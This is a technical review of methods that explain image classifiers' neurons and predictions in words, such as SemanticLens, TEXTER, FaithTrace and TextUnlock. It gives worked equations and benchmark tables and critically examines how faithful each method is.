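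v_k = (1/|E_k|) Σ_{x ∈ E_k} F(x)

Averaging reduces the influence of things that appear in only a few crops. For vision transformers, Dreyer and colleagues approximate the cropping with enlarged activation maps. They also treat each transformer feature as two neurons, one for its highest activations and one for its lowest, because these features can be strongly negative.

To search for a phrase with embedding t, SemanticLens computes

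a_k = cos(v_k, t) − cos(v_k, t₀)

where t₀ is the embedding of the template without a concept, such as "an image of". If the two similarities are 0.27 and 0.22, the neuron scores 0.05. In one analysis, Dreyer and colleagues left neurons below 0.025 unlabelled.

In ResNet50v2, a ResNet-50 trained for longer, a search for "person" found one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. Other searches found neurons for watermarks and bioluminescence. In the last layer, 146 of the 2,048 neurons were labeled "dog".

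A search always returns a top result, however, even if the network has never learned the concept. For "Hamburg", the results were neurons for maritime scenes and harbours, which Dreyer and colleagues interpret as a representation of the city. The same neurons might score just as high for "Rotterdam". Failed searches are also hard to interpret. No neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that more training data could fill this gap, but the network could already represent a breed with a combination of neurons rather than a single one.

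*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* groups SemanticLens with methods that map a model's space into CLIP space, although SemanticLens fits no such map, or aligner. An aligner can misplace a picture's features in CLIP space, especially if the picture is unlike those used to fit it. SemanticLens avoids this error by giving CLIP the picture itself, but the neuron then affects the result only through the choice of pictures and crops. Thirty examples are 0.06% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Two neurons with the same top crops get the same vector even if they behave differently on everything else. An aligner, by contrast, is fitted to the activations on all its training pictures.

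The methods also handle duplicate neurons differently. If two neurons always have the same activation, SemanticLens gives them the same vector. An aligner's regression can split their combined weights between them in any proportion without changing the fit, so one neuron's weights alone are a poor guide to its meaning.

### Clarity, redundancy and mixed meanings

A neuron's average vector can be misleading if its top pictures have little in common. Dreyer and colleagues therefore define clarity as the average cosine similarity between all pairs of its n example embeddings:

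clarity_k = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(F(x_i), F(x_j))

For example, three crops with embeddings (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have pairwise similarities of 1, 0 and 0, so clarity, their average, is 0.33. Polysemanticity measures whether the examples have more than one meaning. The examples are split into two clusters, the embeddings in each are summed, and polysemanticity is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sums. Here the sums are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so polysemanticity is 1.

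Redundancy applies to a whole layer of m neurons. It is the average similarity between each neuron and its closest match:

redundancy = (1/m) Σ_k max_{j≠k} cos(v_k, v_j)

Neurons that look redundant by this measure may still have different functions. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a fish, which are similar in meaning but could help a classifier tell the two animals apart. Low clarity is also ambiguous, because the example images for a neuron that represents an abstract property, such as a silvery texture, can vary widely.

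In user studies, the computed measures of similarity, clarity and polysemanticity correlated above 0.74 with people's judgements. The researchers first removed participants who did badly on control questions, which left 59 of 108 results in the similarity study. Those who remained picked the odd one out of three sets of pictures 85.6% of the time, compared with over 97% for the embeddings. Crowd workers have an incentive to hurry, so the 85.6% probably understates how well people can do this task. More importantly, the studies test whether the measures describe the example pictures well, not whether the examples describe the neuron.

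### Audits of trained models

Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to check which concepts ResNet50v2 relies on for the class "ox". They scored every relevant neuron against a list of valid concepts, such as "curved horns", and a list of spurious ones, such as "palm tree". Neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people contributed to the prediction. All three often appear in ImageNet's ox pictures, some of which show farmers ploughing.

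They then tested the classifier on generated pictures that contained spurious cues but no ox. When the pictures contained one cue at a time, the ox logit separated them from real ox pictures almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. When the pictures combined cues, showing an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and the classifier ranked "ox" among its top five predictions for more than half of them.

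A comparison with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, provides better evidence for the labels. The audit had found palm-tree neurons for "ox" in ResNet50v2 but not in VGG-16. When the generated scenes had palm trees instead of savanna, ResNet50v2 reacted much more strongly than VGG-16, as expected from the labels.

The audit of 26 other ImageNet classes found spurious or background concepts in every one, including snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". Such results are fairly easy to obtain because a neuron's relevance was its highest value on any test picture of the class, so one unusual picture could be enough to make a neuron seem relevant. The lists of valid concepts also had only about 15 phrases per class, and a legitimate feature missing from the list would count against the model.

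Dreyer and colleagues audited a VGG-16 trained to detect melanoma in pictures of skin, using a CLIP model trained on skin lesions. They found neurons for valid signs, such as a blue-white veil, but also for rulers, plasters and red skin. The network used red skin and blue plasters as strong evidence against melanoma.

The researchers tried removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer and, separately, retraining the network on pictures with artificial rulers, plasters and red skin added at random. Both corrections raised accuracy on clean pictures, especially for melanoma (from 71.4% to 72.8%). But when the researchers added a red tint to clean pictures without melanoma, the pruned network's accuracy still fell by over 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. The labels had correctly revealed a problem, but the neurons identified through them were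 not the only ones responsible for it.

### Testing labels with generated pictures

Dreyer and colleagues also tested the labels themselves, with a procedure adapted from an earlier benchmark called CoSy. For every candidate label, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced 40 pictures. If a label is good, its pictures should activate the neuron strongly. With A(t) as the neuron's average activation on the pictures for label t, the score is

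φ(t) = (A(t) − min A) / (max A − min A)

where the minimum and maximum are taken over all candidates. A score of 1 means that no other label's pictures activate the neuron more. The test covered 200 neurons in the last feature layer of each of five networks and compared SemanticLens with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, a method that uses labelled images. The candidates came from ImageNet's class names, Broden, and PACO, a dataset of object parts and attributes.

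| Network and candidates | Random label | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2, ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.754 |
| ResNet50v2, Broden | 0.086 | 0.343 | 0.490 | 0.448 |
| ResNet50v2, PACO | 0.129 | 0.279 | 0.448 | 0.488 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.179 | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.635 |
| VGG-16, Broden | 0.196 | 0.465 | 0.493 | 0.394 |
| VGG-16, PACO | 0.240 | 0.382 | 0.476 | 0.508 |

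All three methods clearly beat random labels, but many scores are around 0.5 or lower, so for many neurons other candidates would have produced much stronger activations. SemanticLens beat CLIP-Dissect on PACO in four of the five networks, by small margins. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that cropping helps with object parts, which fill only a small area of a picture. CLIP-Dissect did better on Broden in all five networks. With the best settings for each method, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.588 over all networks and candidate lists, and SemanticLens averaged 0.542. Dreyer and colleagues suggest giving the most strongly activating pictures more weight, as SoftWPMI does, instead of averaging all 30 equally.

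Labels for early layers were much less informative. In the first block of ResNet50v2, with Broden's concepts, random labels scored 0.505, SemanticLens 0.534 and CLIP-Dissect 0.565. This may be because few of the candidate concepts suit these neurons. If so, the weakest and strongest responses are close together, and even a random label can score well.

Using new pictures makes this a better test than asking people about the top activations, but it can't separate a concept from things that usually accompany it. Generated pictures of zebras have stripes, so "zebra" would score well for a neuron that responds only to stripes. Testing the neuron on pictures of striped shirts and of zebras with their stripes removed would show whether it responds to zebras or to stripes.

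## Mapping text into the classifier's own space

The aligner and SemanticLens both make their final comparison in CLIP space. One can instead map the phrase into the classifier's feature space. The map turns "striped" into a vector of 2,048 numbers and leaves ResNet-50's feature vector unchanged. ResNet-50's head already holds 1,000 such vectors, the class weights w_k, so a mapped phrase works like the weights of an extra class. Radford and colleagues also describe the output of CLIP's text encoder as classifier weights.

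Mapping text into the classifier's space might distort the model less than mapping its features into CLIP's space, because the features stay unchanged. A phrase's score is a dot product with the same feature vector that produces the logits. One can also fit the map to the head's weights, which the ordinary aligner never uses.

### Comparing the two directions

Leaving the features alone guarantees less than one might expect. For an aligner h(z) = Wᵀz + b and a phrase with embedding t,

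h(z) · t = z · (Wt) + b · t

The right-hand side compares the original features z with a phrase that W has mapped into the classifier's space. In the earlier two-feature example, Wᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (2, 0), b is (0, 2), and z = (1, 2) maps to (3, 4) in CLIP space. For a phrase at (0.6, 0.8), the score in CLIP space is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. W maps this phrase to (2.2, 0.6) in the classifier's space. Its dot product with z is 3.4, and adding b · t = 1.6 gives the same score of 5.

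Since b · t is the same for every picture, both directions rank pictures identically by dot product. They differ only under cosine similarity, which divides by the length of h(z) in one case and the length of z in the other. The data used to fit the map therefore matter more than its direction.

Moayeri and colleagues fitted their reverse map to pairs of image embeddings, as they did for the aligner, but with CLIP as the source. They give no figures for how much less effective it was. If CLIP's lower dimensionality is the cause, as they suggest, the reverse map should work better for the small DeiT, which has only 384 features.

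The gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings could also be responsible. The reverse map learns from image embeddings but is then applied to text embeddings, which lie in a different part of CLIP space. The forward aligner never receives text as input.

### Fitting the map to the classification head

The proposal that Moayeri and colleagues left untested, the equation T Wᵀ = V, needs no pictures. They hoped that it would preserve the model's behaviour while still allowing comparisons with text. Row k of the equation is

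v_k = W t_k

where t_k is the embedding of the class name and v_k the class's weight vector. Solving the equation therefore means finding a linear map that turns each class name into the weights for that class. The same W can then carry any other phrase into the classifier's space.

*CAST* (2026) solves a closely related problem, which is adding new classes to a trained classifier rather than explaining it. Without using pictures, it fits a map from CLIP text embeddings to the classifier's weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients and has an exact solution. On four benchmarks and eleven architectures, it matched or beat maps that others had trained by gradient descent, also without pictures. This is encouraging for the proposal, but recognising a new animal from its name is an easier test than scoring a texture or a setting.

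The main difficulty is a shortage of data. Predicting each coordinate of the weight vector from CLIP's 512 dimensions means fitting 513 unknowns, including an intercept, and ImageNet supplies only 1,000 class names. That is about two examples per unknown, compared with about 125 for an aligner fitted to a fifth of ImageNet's pictures. A head with more classes would provide more examples. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) pairs the class names of ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection, with the matching head weights and learns maps that bring both into a shared space. These pairs can supplement or replace ordinary image-text data, and training takes less than two minutes on one GPU.

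### Zero-shot natural language explanations

Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, used a text-to-classifier map to write whole sentences about a prediction. Their text encoder is not CLIP's but MPNet, a sentence encoder trained only on text. They put each ImageNet class name into the prompt "an image of a {class}", encode it as s_k, and train a small network, an MLP, to predict the direction of the class's weight vector:

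L = Σ_k (1 − cos(MLP(s_k), w_k))

The classifier and the text encoder stay fixed. Training takes about ten seconds because it uses only 1,000 pairs of vectors. To get more out of this small dataset, Sammani and Deligiannis randomly drop part of the text embedding during training and add a layer that learns to scale each output between 0 and 1.

The language model GPT-2 then writes the explanation:

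1. GPT-2 starts from a short prompt such as "Photo of" and proposes its 512 most likely next tokens.
2. MPNet and the MLP turn each of the 512 possible continuations into a vector. A softmax over their cosine similarities to the picture's feature vector gives a target distribution.
3. Training adjusts a few vectors attached to GPT-2's attention layers so that its predictions move towards the target. GPT-2 then chooses the next token.

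The procedure produces 20 sentences of up to 20 tokens each, and CLIP selects the one that best fits the picture. Each explanation takes about 35 seconds.

In one example, ResNet-50 mistook a leatherback turtle for a volcano, and the explanation mentioned lava flows and "a bright red glow". Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that the classifier is sensitive to changes in colour. They may be right, but the explanation could also have come from the word "volcano". When ResNet-50 predicts "volcano", the feature vector has a large dot product with that class's weights, so any phrase that MPNet places near "volcano" will tend to score well. Comparing red and grey pictures that ResNet-50 classifies as volcanoes would test this. If "a bright red glow" scored equally high for both, the phrase would not be evidence that the classifier responded to red in the turtle picture.

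The researchers compared their explanations with those of four models trained on ImageNet-X, a dataset of explanations for ImageNet's categories. CLIP's score for how well the sentence fits the picture was 30.56 for ResNet-50, against at most 28.53 for the trained models. But each of the researchers' sentences was already the best of 20 by the same score, and a sentence can fit a picture without explaining the prediction.

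Another of their measures does involve the classifier. It compares the classifier's features for the original image with its features for a picture that Stable Diffusion draws from the explanation. For ResNet-50, the cosine similarity was 0.708, compared with 0.703 to 0.710 for the trained models. For DINOv2-B, it was 0.314, below the trained models' 0.354 to 0.362. Sammani and Deligiannis consider this measure flawed because it ignores the length of the vectors, although their own training loss ignores it too.

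The comparison only weakly supports faithfulness. The trained models' sentences have identical CLIP scores for every classifier tested, so they evidently did not depend on the classifier. Sentences written without access to ResNet-50's features matched those features about as well as sentences optimised to match them. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) also objects that the method uses the whole feature vector rather than the evidence behind the decision.

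### What determines the vector for "striped"

Sammani and Deligiannis argue that their method is faithful because it learns to reproduce the head's weights, whereas aligning a new text encoder with the features would replace them. The argument is good when applied to the class names used in training. But no class is called "striped", so the vector for that word depends on how the map generalises.

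A linear map makes the problem easy to follow. Suppose a text encoder places "horse" at (1, 0), "zebra" at (1, 1) and "striped" at (0, 1). Then "striped" equals "zebra" minus "horse", and a linear map that reproduces both class weights must give

w_striped = w_zebra − w_horse

Apart from the offsets, a picture's score for "striped" is now its zebra logit minus its horse logit. If savanna grass raises the zebra logit more than the horse logit, it raises the score for "striped". A striped shirt scores high only if ResNet-50 gives it a higher logit for zebra than for horse.

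The same holds for any phrase under ridge regression. The mapped phrase is always a weighted sum of the class weights, so its score is a weighted sum of the logits, again without the offsets. Such a score cannot respond to the 1,048 or more directions that ResNet-50's head doesn't use. This helps when studying predictions, but it also means the score can't detect a tree that the encoder represents and the head doesn't use. An MLP's output is not limited to weighted sums of the class weights, although those weights are still its only training targets.

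A phrase may also contain something that no class name covers. If "striped" had a third coordinate that was zero for every class name, ridge regression would ignore that coordinate. *CAST* measures this kind of gap with a "semantic extrapolation residual", computed from the text embeddings alone. The residual predicted which new classes the method would handle badly. One could calculate it for "striped" before trusting the score, but a small residual would not guarantee that the score is reliable. In the example above, the residual should be zero, yet the score still responds to savanna grass.

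Sammani and Deligiannis tested generalisation by training the map on 900 ImageNet classes and using it to produce weights for the other 100. ResNet-50 then correctly classified 50.88% of the images from the new classes when choosing among those 100, and 33.28% when choosing among all 1,000. Guessing would give 1% and 0.1%. Across all the classifiers tested, accuracy ranged from about 33% to 58% with 100 options and from about 2% to 33% with 1,000. The map transfers some meaning to new names, but these are names of objects, like the ones it learned from.

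The text encoder also affected the result. With the same ResNet-50, accuracy on the new classes in the harder task was 24.16% with one encoder and 33.28% with another. Removing both techniques for stretching the data lowered accuracy to 5.86%. The vector for an unfamiliar phrase therefore depends partly on choices unrelated to ResNet-50. Sammani and Deligiannis call the problem ill-posed, meaning that it has no unique solution or that the correct one is hard to determine.

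A map that generalises better to new phrases may also be less accurate on the classes it was trained on, making it a worse copy of the original head. In the harder task, ResNet-50 with an earlier method, ICIS, scored 74.18% on the 900 training classes and 13.04% on the new ones. With the MLP of Sammani and Deligiannis, it scored 66.77% and 33.28%.

The closest test of "striped" uses DTD, a collection of texture photographs in 47 categories, including "striped". With a map trained on ImageNet's class names, ResNet-50 named 14.36% of the textures correctly, and BEiT-L/16, the best of the mapped classifiers, named 20.27%. Guessing would give about 2%, and CLIP reaches 41.7%. So the map does get some information about textures from class names, but both classifiers still mislabel most of the pictures. Sammani and Deligiannis don't report the accuracy for "striped" alone.

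These errors could come from the map or from ResNet-50's features. A ResNet-50 trained on DTD's labels reaches 69.47% in later work by the same group, but that training may also have changed the encoder. A linear classifier trained on the unchanged ImageNet features would separate the two explanations.

Sammani and Deligiannis also cite a test with descriptive phrases as evidence of faithfulness. They found the phrases that best matched the features, added them to the class names, and used the longer text to produce new class weights. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 72.35% to 79.44% for the vision transformer ViT-L/16. However, the lower figure is exactly what one gets by combining the map's accuracy on its 900 training classes (80.14%) with its accuracy on the 100 new ones (2.22%):

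0.9 × 80.14 + 0.1 × 2.22 = 72.35

Omitting the 100 classes alone lowered the score by nearly eight points, slightly more than the phrases appeared to add. Sammani and Deligiannis say they train the map on all 1,000 names for applications of this kind. If they did so only for the test with added phrases, the extra class names could explain the whole improvement. Adding random phrases under the same conditions would show whether they do.

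### Matching the classifier's own predictions

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, reversed the direction again. Their method, TextUnlock, sends the image features through an MLP into the space of MiniLM, another text-only encoder. If o_k is the probability that the original classifier gives class k, and s_k is the similarity between the mapped features and the class name, training minimises

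L = −Σ_k o_k log( exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j) )

This method uses the classifier's own predictions as targets, so it is close to the variant that Moayeri and colleagues mentioned, but it replaces the affine map with an MLP and CLIP with MiniLM.

TextUnlock preserves accuracy much better than the earlier map. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.13% to 75.80%, and the average loss over 40 classifiers is about 0.2 points. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, so the share of pictures on which they agree would be a better measure.

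In the 2026 version of the paper, Sammani and colleagues argue that explaining a classifier in CLIP space "in practice amounts to interpreting the CLIP model itself". TextUnlock avoids CLIP, but its descriptions still depend on MiniLM. For the bird "drake", the associated concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric". The classifier could not have learned about Rihanna from photographs of ducks, so these concepts evidently come from MiniLM, which links "drake" more strongly to the musician than to the bird. For "African grey", a parrot, the concepts included "Tanzania" and "purple".

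Sammani and colleagues respond that CLIP-based methods make similar mistakes and that "duck" was also among the top concepts for "drake". They add that the wrong associations make up only about 0.01% of the prediction score. But the concept bank has 20,000 words, so the average word contributes 0.005%. They also report that a concept list tailored to ImageNet reduces the problem considerably.

They then build a concept bottleneck without any further training. If f̃ holds the mapped features, C the concept embeddings and U the class-name embeddings, the class scores are

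S = (f̃ Cᵀ)(C Uᵀ) = f̃ (CᵀC) Uᵀ

The first bracket scores each concept for the picture, and the second weights each concept by its similarity to the class name. ResNet-50 reaches 73.9% accuracy this way, but that is poor evidence that the concepts are meaningful, because the predictions are the same as without a bottleneck if CᵀC is a multiple of the identity matrix. Twenty thousand random directions in MiniLM's 384-dimensional space would nearly satisfy this condition.

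The concept weights also come entirely from the text encoder. In one example, the top concept for a dumbbell was an arm lifting it. This explanation is plausible because Kim and colleagues had found that arms mattered to a classifier's "dumbbell" predictions. But MiniLM probably associates dumbbells with lifting arms, so TextUnlock would give that concept a high weight even for a classifier trained only on dumbbells lying on the floor.

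To test whether the concepts matter, Sammani and colleagues chose ten ImageNet classes and five relevant concepts for each, then set the scores of the correct class's concepts to zero. The accuracy of ResNet-50's bottleneck fell from 96.8% to 76.0%. The drop shows that the bottleneck uses these concepts, but this follows largely from its design. Concepts whose names resemble the class name have the largest weights, so removing them lowers that class's score whether or not the original classifier relied on them.

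## Separating what drives a prediction from what is visible

The method of Moayeri and colleagues can return the word "cushions" for a photograph that a classifier labels "cat". Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto give this example in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (December 2025). The word may describe the photograph well, and the classifier's features may well encode cushions, but the word doesn't explain why the classifier predicted "cat".

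The aligner has no access to the classification head, so a phrase ranks high if it fits the picture as a whole, regardless of which class the head predicts.

Yamauchi and colleagues have proposed two remedies. TEXTER (December 2025) changes the aligner's input, while FaithTrace (May 2026) keeps the input unchanged and ranks phrases by their effect on the class logit. For each prediction, both methods choose from 130 short phrases. GPT-3.5-turbo generates 100 of them from the class name alone, and Qwen2.5-VL, which also receives the photograph, generates the other 30.

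### How TEXTER isolates the features behind a prediction

TEXTER first finds the features ("neurons") that contribute most to the predicted class. It uses integrated gradients, a technique that moves the features in a straight line from a baseline z′ to their actual values z and averages the gradient of the logit along the way. The contribution of feature j to class c is

s_j = (z_j − z′_j) × average of ∂logit_c/∂z_j along the path

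TEXTER uses 100 steps and a baseline of zero. When the head is linear, the gradient is the same at every step, so each feature's contribution is w_j z_j, its value times its weight for the class. For example, if z is (3, 4) and the class weights are (1, 2), the contributions are 3 and 8, which add up to the logit of 11 (ignoring the offset).

TEXTER keeps the six features with the highest contributions and generates an image that activates them strongly. It does this through feature visualisation, in which an optimiser repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the sum of the six activations. Unconstrained optimisation tends to produce unnatural noise, so TEXTER uses MACO, which describes the image as a sum of waves, keeps their strengths fixed and adjusts only their positions. The image after 512 steps is called the "concept image".

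TEXTER then passes the concept image's features through the aligner and returns the phrases most similar to the result. Concept images often repeat a pattern, so TEXTER does this for six random crops and averages the similarities. For the cat, it returns "whisker spots".

The photograph affects the concept image only through the choice of six features. Two cat photographs with the same top six features would get the same concept image, apart from random variation in the optimisation. "Whisker spots" therefore names something the six features respond to, which may not be visible in this photograph. The six features may also supply only a small part of the logit, since ResNet-50 has 2,048 features.

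### Sparse autoencoders

Single features are a poor starting point if each of them mixes several concepts. TEXTER therefore has an optional extra step, a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites the feature vector as a much longer list in which most entries are zero, in the hope that each entry stands for one thing. TEXTER's version computes

Ψ(z) = TopK( W_enc (z − b_pre) )

where TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that a second matrix, W_dec, can recover the original features, by minimising

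‖z − W_dec Ψ(z)‖²

The list is eight times as long as the feature vector, and TopK keeps 10% of its entries. For ResNet-50, the list has 16,384 entries, of which about 1,638 are active for any one picture. This is only a fifth fewer than the original 2,048 features, so the list is sparse only relative to its length. TEXTER then picks its six neurons from this list instead of from the original features.

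To test whether the concept images preserve what drove the prediction, Yamauchi and colleagues passed 1,000 of them back through the classifiers and counted how often the originally predicted class ranked first.

| Classifier | Without the autoencoder | With it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50 trained with DINO | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 0.11 | 0.99 |
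| Small vision transformer trained with DINO (DINO ViT-S/8) | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The autoencoder greatly improved the results for the two transformers but worsened them for all three ResNets. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the improvement to transformers entangling concepts in their features. The sign of the features may also help explain it. If a feature has the value −2 and the weight −3, it contributes +6 to the logit and may be among the top six. Feature visualisation then raises the feature, and at +2 it contributes −6. ResNet features cannot be negative, so they don't have this problem. One could separate the two explanations by pushing each transformer feature towards the sign it had in the photograph, without an autoencoder.

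A high recovery rate is also easier to reach than it may seem, because the optimiser raises the features that favour the class. On average, ResNet-50 was 1.19 times as confident in the concept images made without the autoencoder as in the original photographs. For the ViT with the autoencoder, the top class was almost always the same, but the full set of logits had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 to the original set.

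### TEXTER against Text-To-Concept

Yamauchi and colleagues compared TEXTER with the 2023 method, which they call Text-To-Concept, and with phrases drawn at random from the bank. They used the top three phrases from each method. The main test used 100 pictures from PASCAL VOC, a dataset whose pictures often contain several objects. For one picture, the classifier predicted "person". Text-To-Concept returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

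These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Measure | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity to TEXTER's concept images, PASCAL VOC | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| CLIP similarity to TEXTER's concept images, ImageNet | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| CLIP similarity to the original photographs, ImageNet | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| Class score as the named region is inserted (higher is better) | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
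| Class score as the named region is deleted (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |

The comparisons in the first two rows are nearly circular, because TEXTER chooses the phrases that best match its concept images and the test then measures how well the phrases match those same images. Text-To-Concept scores higher than TEXTER when the test uses the original photographs instead, as expected from a method that describes the whole picture.

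The last two rows are better evidence because they involve the photograph and the classifier. A segmentation model, CLIPSeg, marks the region that a phrase refers to. The experimenters gradually add that region to a blank image, or delete it from the photograph, and track the score of the predicted class. TEXTER did better than Text-To-Concept on both measures for all five classifiers, though sometimes only slightly. The largest gap was for the DINO ResNet-50, where TEXTER's deletion score was 0.288 and Text-To-Concept's was 0.338 (lower is better). For ResNet-50, Text-To-Concept did slightly worse than random phrases.

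This test shows that TEXTER is better at finding the right object, but it can't show that it finds the right property, because "hair" and "facial expression" select almost the same pixels. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that "cat body" and "striped pattern" also select almost the same pixels on a cat.

They also used TEXTER to investigate why a classifier had labelled a water snake as a stick insect. For the stick insect class, TEXTER returned "slender antennae" and "slender body segments", and they concluded that the classifier had misread twigs in the background as the insect's limbs. They may be right, but TEXTER built the concept image from features that favour "stick insect", so it would probably return phrases about stick insects for almost any picture with that label. Painting out the twigs and rerunning the classifier would show whether they caused the mistake.

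### One set of features, two classifiers

A more direct test attaches two heads to the same encoder, so that the picture and its features stay the same and only the basis of the decision changes. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with simple computer-generated scenes of red or blue cubes and balls. One linear head distinguished the shapes and the other the colours. For a picture of a red ball, the correct explanation is "ball" for the first head and "red" for the second. Text-To-Concept would give the same explanation for both because it doesn't use the head.

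TextCAM works channel by channel. For each of the encoder's channels, it takes the pictures with the highest and lowest activations, embeds them with CLIP, and finds the direction p_j that best separates the two sets. It then adds up these directions:

T_c(x) = Σ_j w_j a_j p_j

Here a_j is the channel's average activation for the picture, and w_j is its importance for class c. If w_j is the weight in a linear head, then w_j a_j is the same contribution that TEXTER computes with integrated gradients. TextCAM uses all the contributions instead of the top six, and it needs no artificial image. Finally, it searches for a few phrases whose embeddings add up to approximately T_c.

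With a bank of six words (three colours and three shapes), TextCAM's top word for each head was correct on all 100 test pictures, even when the experimenters added yellow cylinders as a distraction. Heat maps of the image areas the two heads relied on were nearly identical in the examples shown, so the words provided information that the heat maps did not.

The test is clean but easy, because the correct word was always the name of the predicted class and TextCAM only had to translate the head's weights into that name. It's harder to detect a cue that differs from the class name, such as a shape classifier's reliance on colour. Zhao and colleagues trained such a classifier on scenes in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls red and 90% of the cylinders yellow. They report that TextCAM's top words shifted from colours to shapes after they zeroed the channels carrying colour, but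 they give no counts.

The TextCAM paper also compares classifiers trained on different styles of picture. The method gave mostly shape words for those trained on sketches and relatively more colour words for those trained on clip art. This fits what the classifiers probably rely on, but sketches have little colour, so a method that only described the pictures might have given the same result.

### How a phrase changes the logit

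The other approach is to measure how the logit would change if the features moved towards a phrase. Kim and colleagues measured this sensitivity with vectors made from example pictures, and *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) uses vectors made from text instead. It fits a linear map from CLIP space to the classifier's space and another back. The two maps must match image features and also return a text embedding to roughly where it started, so text has some influence on the fit. The mapped phrase v then replaces the concept activation vector. With a linear head, its score for class c is again w_c · v for every picture, so it describes the class "cat" but not any particular photograph of a cat.

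FaithTrace, introduced in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, makes the direction depend on the picture. It starts with the ordinary aligner, h(z) = Wᵀz + b. Let u = h(z) be the mapped features, û the same vector rescaled to length one, and t̂ the phrase's text embedding, also of length one. Their similarity is

s = (t̂ · u) / ‖u‖

The first step is to find how to change u so that s rises fastest. Differentiating the fraction gives

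∂s/∂u = (t̂ − s û) / ‖u‖

This vector is at a right angle to û, since û · t̂ = s. That makes sense because lengthening u would not change the cosine; only turning it does. By the chain rule, the corresponding direction in the classifier's own feature space is

v = W (t̂ − s û) / ‖u‖

FaithTrace rescales v to length one, which gives v̂, and computes the rate at which the logit of the predicted class changes along it:

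directional score = ∇logit_c · v̂

A positive score means that making the features fit the phrase better also raises the logit. FaithTrace returns the phrases with the highest scores.

For example, suppose that h leaves the features unchanged, the features are (3, 4), the phrase is at (1, 0) and the class weights are (1, 2). The features have length 5, so û is (0.6, 0.8) and the similarity is 0.6. Then t̂ − s û is (0.64, −0.48), which becomes (0.8, −0.6) when rescaled to length 1, and the directional score is 1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.4. A step of 0.1 in this direction takes the features to (3.08, 3.94), which raises the similarity to about 0.616 and lowers the logit from 11 to 10.96. The phrase matches the picture fairly well, but changing the features to match it better would lower the class's logit.

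The same phrase has a positive score under the method of Nicolson and colleagues, where v is (1, 0) and w_c · v is 1. The two methods define adding the concept differently. Nicolson and colleagues increase the first feature and leave the second alone. FaithTrace also reduces the second feature, because that too brings the picture closer to the phrase in angle. The second feature has the larger weight, so reducing it makes the score negative. Neither definition is obviously correct, so a negative score from FaithTrace doesn't prove that the concept itself counts against the class.

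### Phrases that count against the prediction

Yamauchi and colleagues calculated directional scores for each method's top phrase on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table shows the share of these phrases with a negative score.

| Classifier | Random phrase | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 44% | 31% | 4% |
| ResNet-50 | 86% | 39% | 25% | 4% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 77% | 35% | 30% | 2% |
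| ViT | 62% | 42% | 27% | 1% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 79% | 49% | 63% | 4% |

FaithTrace could not have lost this comparison, because it chooses the phrase with the highest directional score in the bank and the table measures that score. The remaining negative cases are still informative, since a negative highest score means all 130 phrases have negative scores. This happened for about one picture in 28 with ResNet-50. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute it to gaps in the phrase bank.

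The other columns don't have this problem. Text-To-Concept's phrases had negative scores much less often than random ones, so similarity evidently carries some information about influence. TEXTER did better than Text-To-Concept for four of the five classifiers but worse for the small DINO transformer, where its average score was negative. The comparison may also slightly understate TEXTER's performance on the ResNets, because TEXTER used the sparse autoencoder, which had made their concept images less reliable.

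The column for random phrases is the strangest, because language models had proposed these phrases as signs of the predicted class, yet moving towards them usually lowered its logit. Most of the proposals may have been bad, or zero may not be a neutral score. Because of the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings, moving a picture's features towards any phrase also moves them towards text in general. If that shift lowers the logit, even a relevant phrase can have a negative score. Subtracting the score of a generic phrase such as "a photo", as SemanticLens does with its similarities, would correct for this. The ranking of phrases within a picture would probably change little, but the percentages in the table could change a lot.

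FaithTrace also has roughly the opposite of the "cushions" problem, because its directional score does not require the concept to be in the picture. If orange feathers strongly favour the class "brambling", the phrase "orange plumage" could score high for a photograph that shows no orange feathers.

The photograph affects the direction through the term s û, but usually not by much. The average similarity between phrases and photographs in the TEXTER comparison was about 0.31. At a similarity of 0.3, t̂ − s û is within 18 degrees of t̂ for any photograph, although W may enlarge the difference. The explanation may depend on the photograph mostly through the 30 phrases, which come from the model that was given the photograph.

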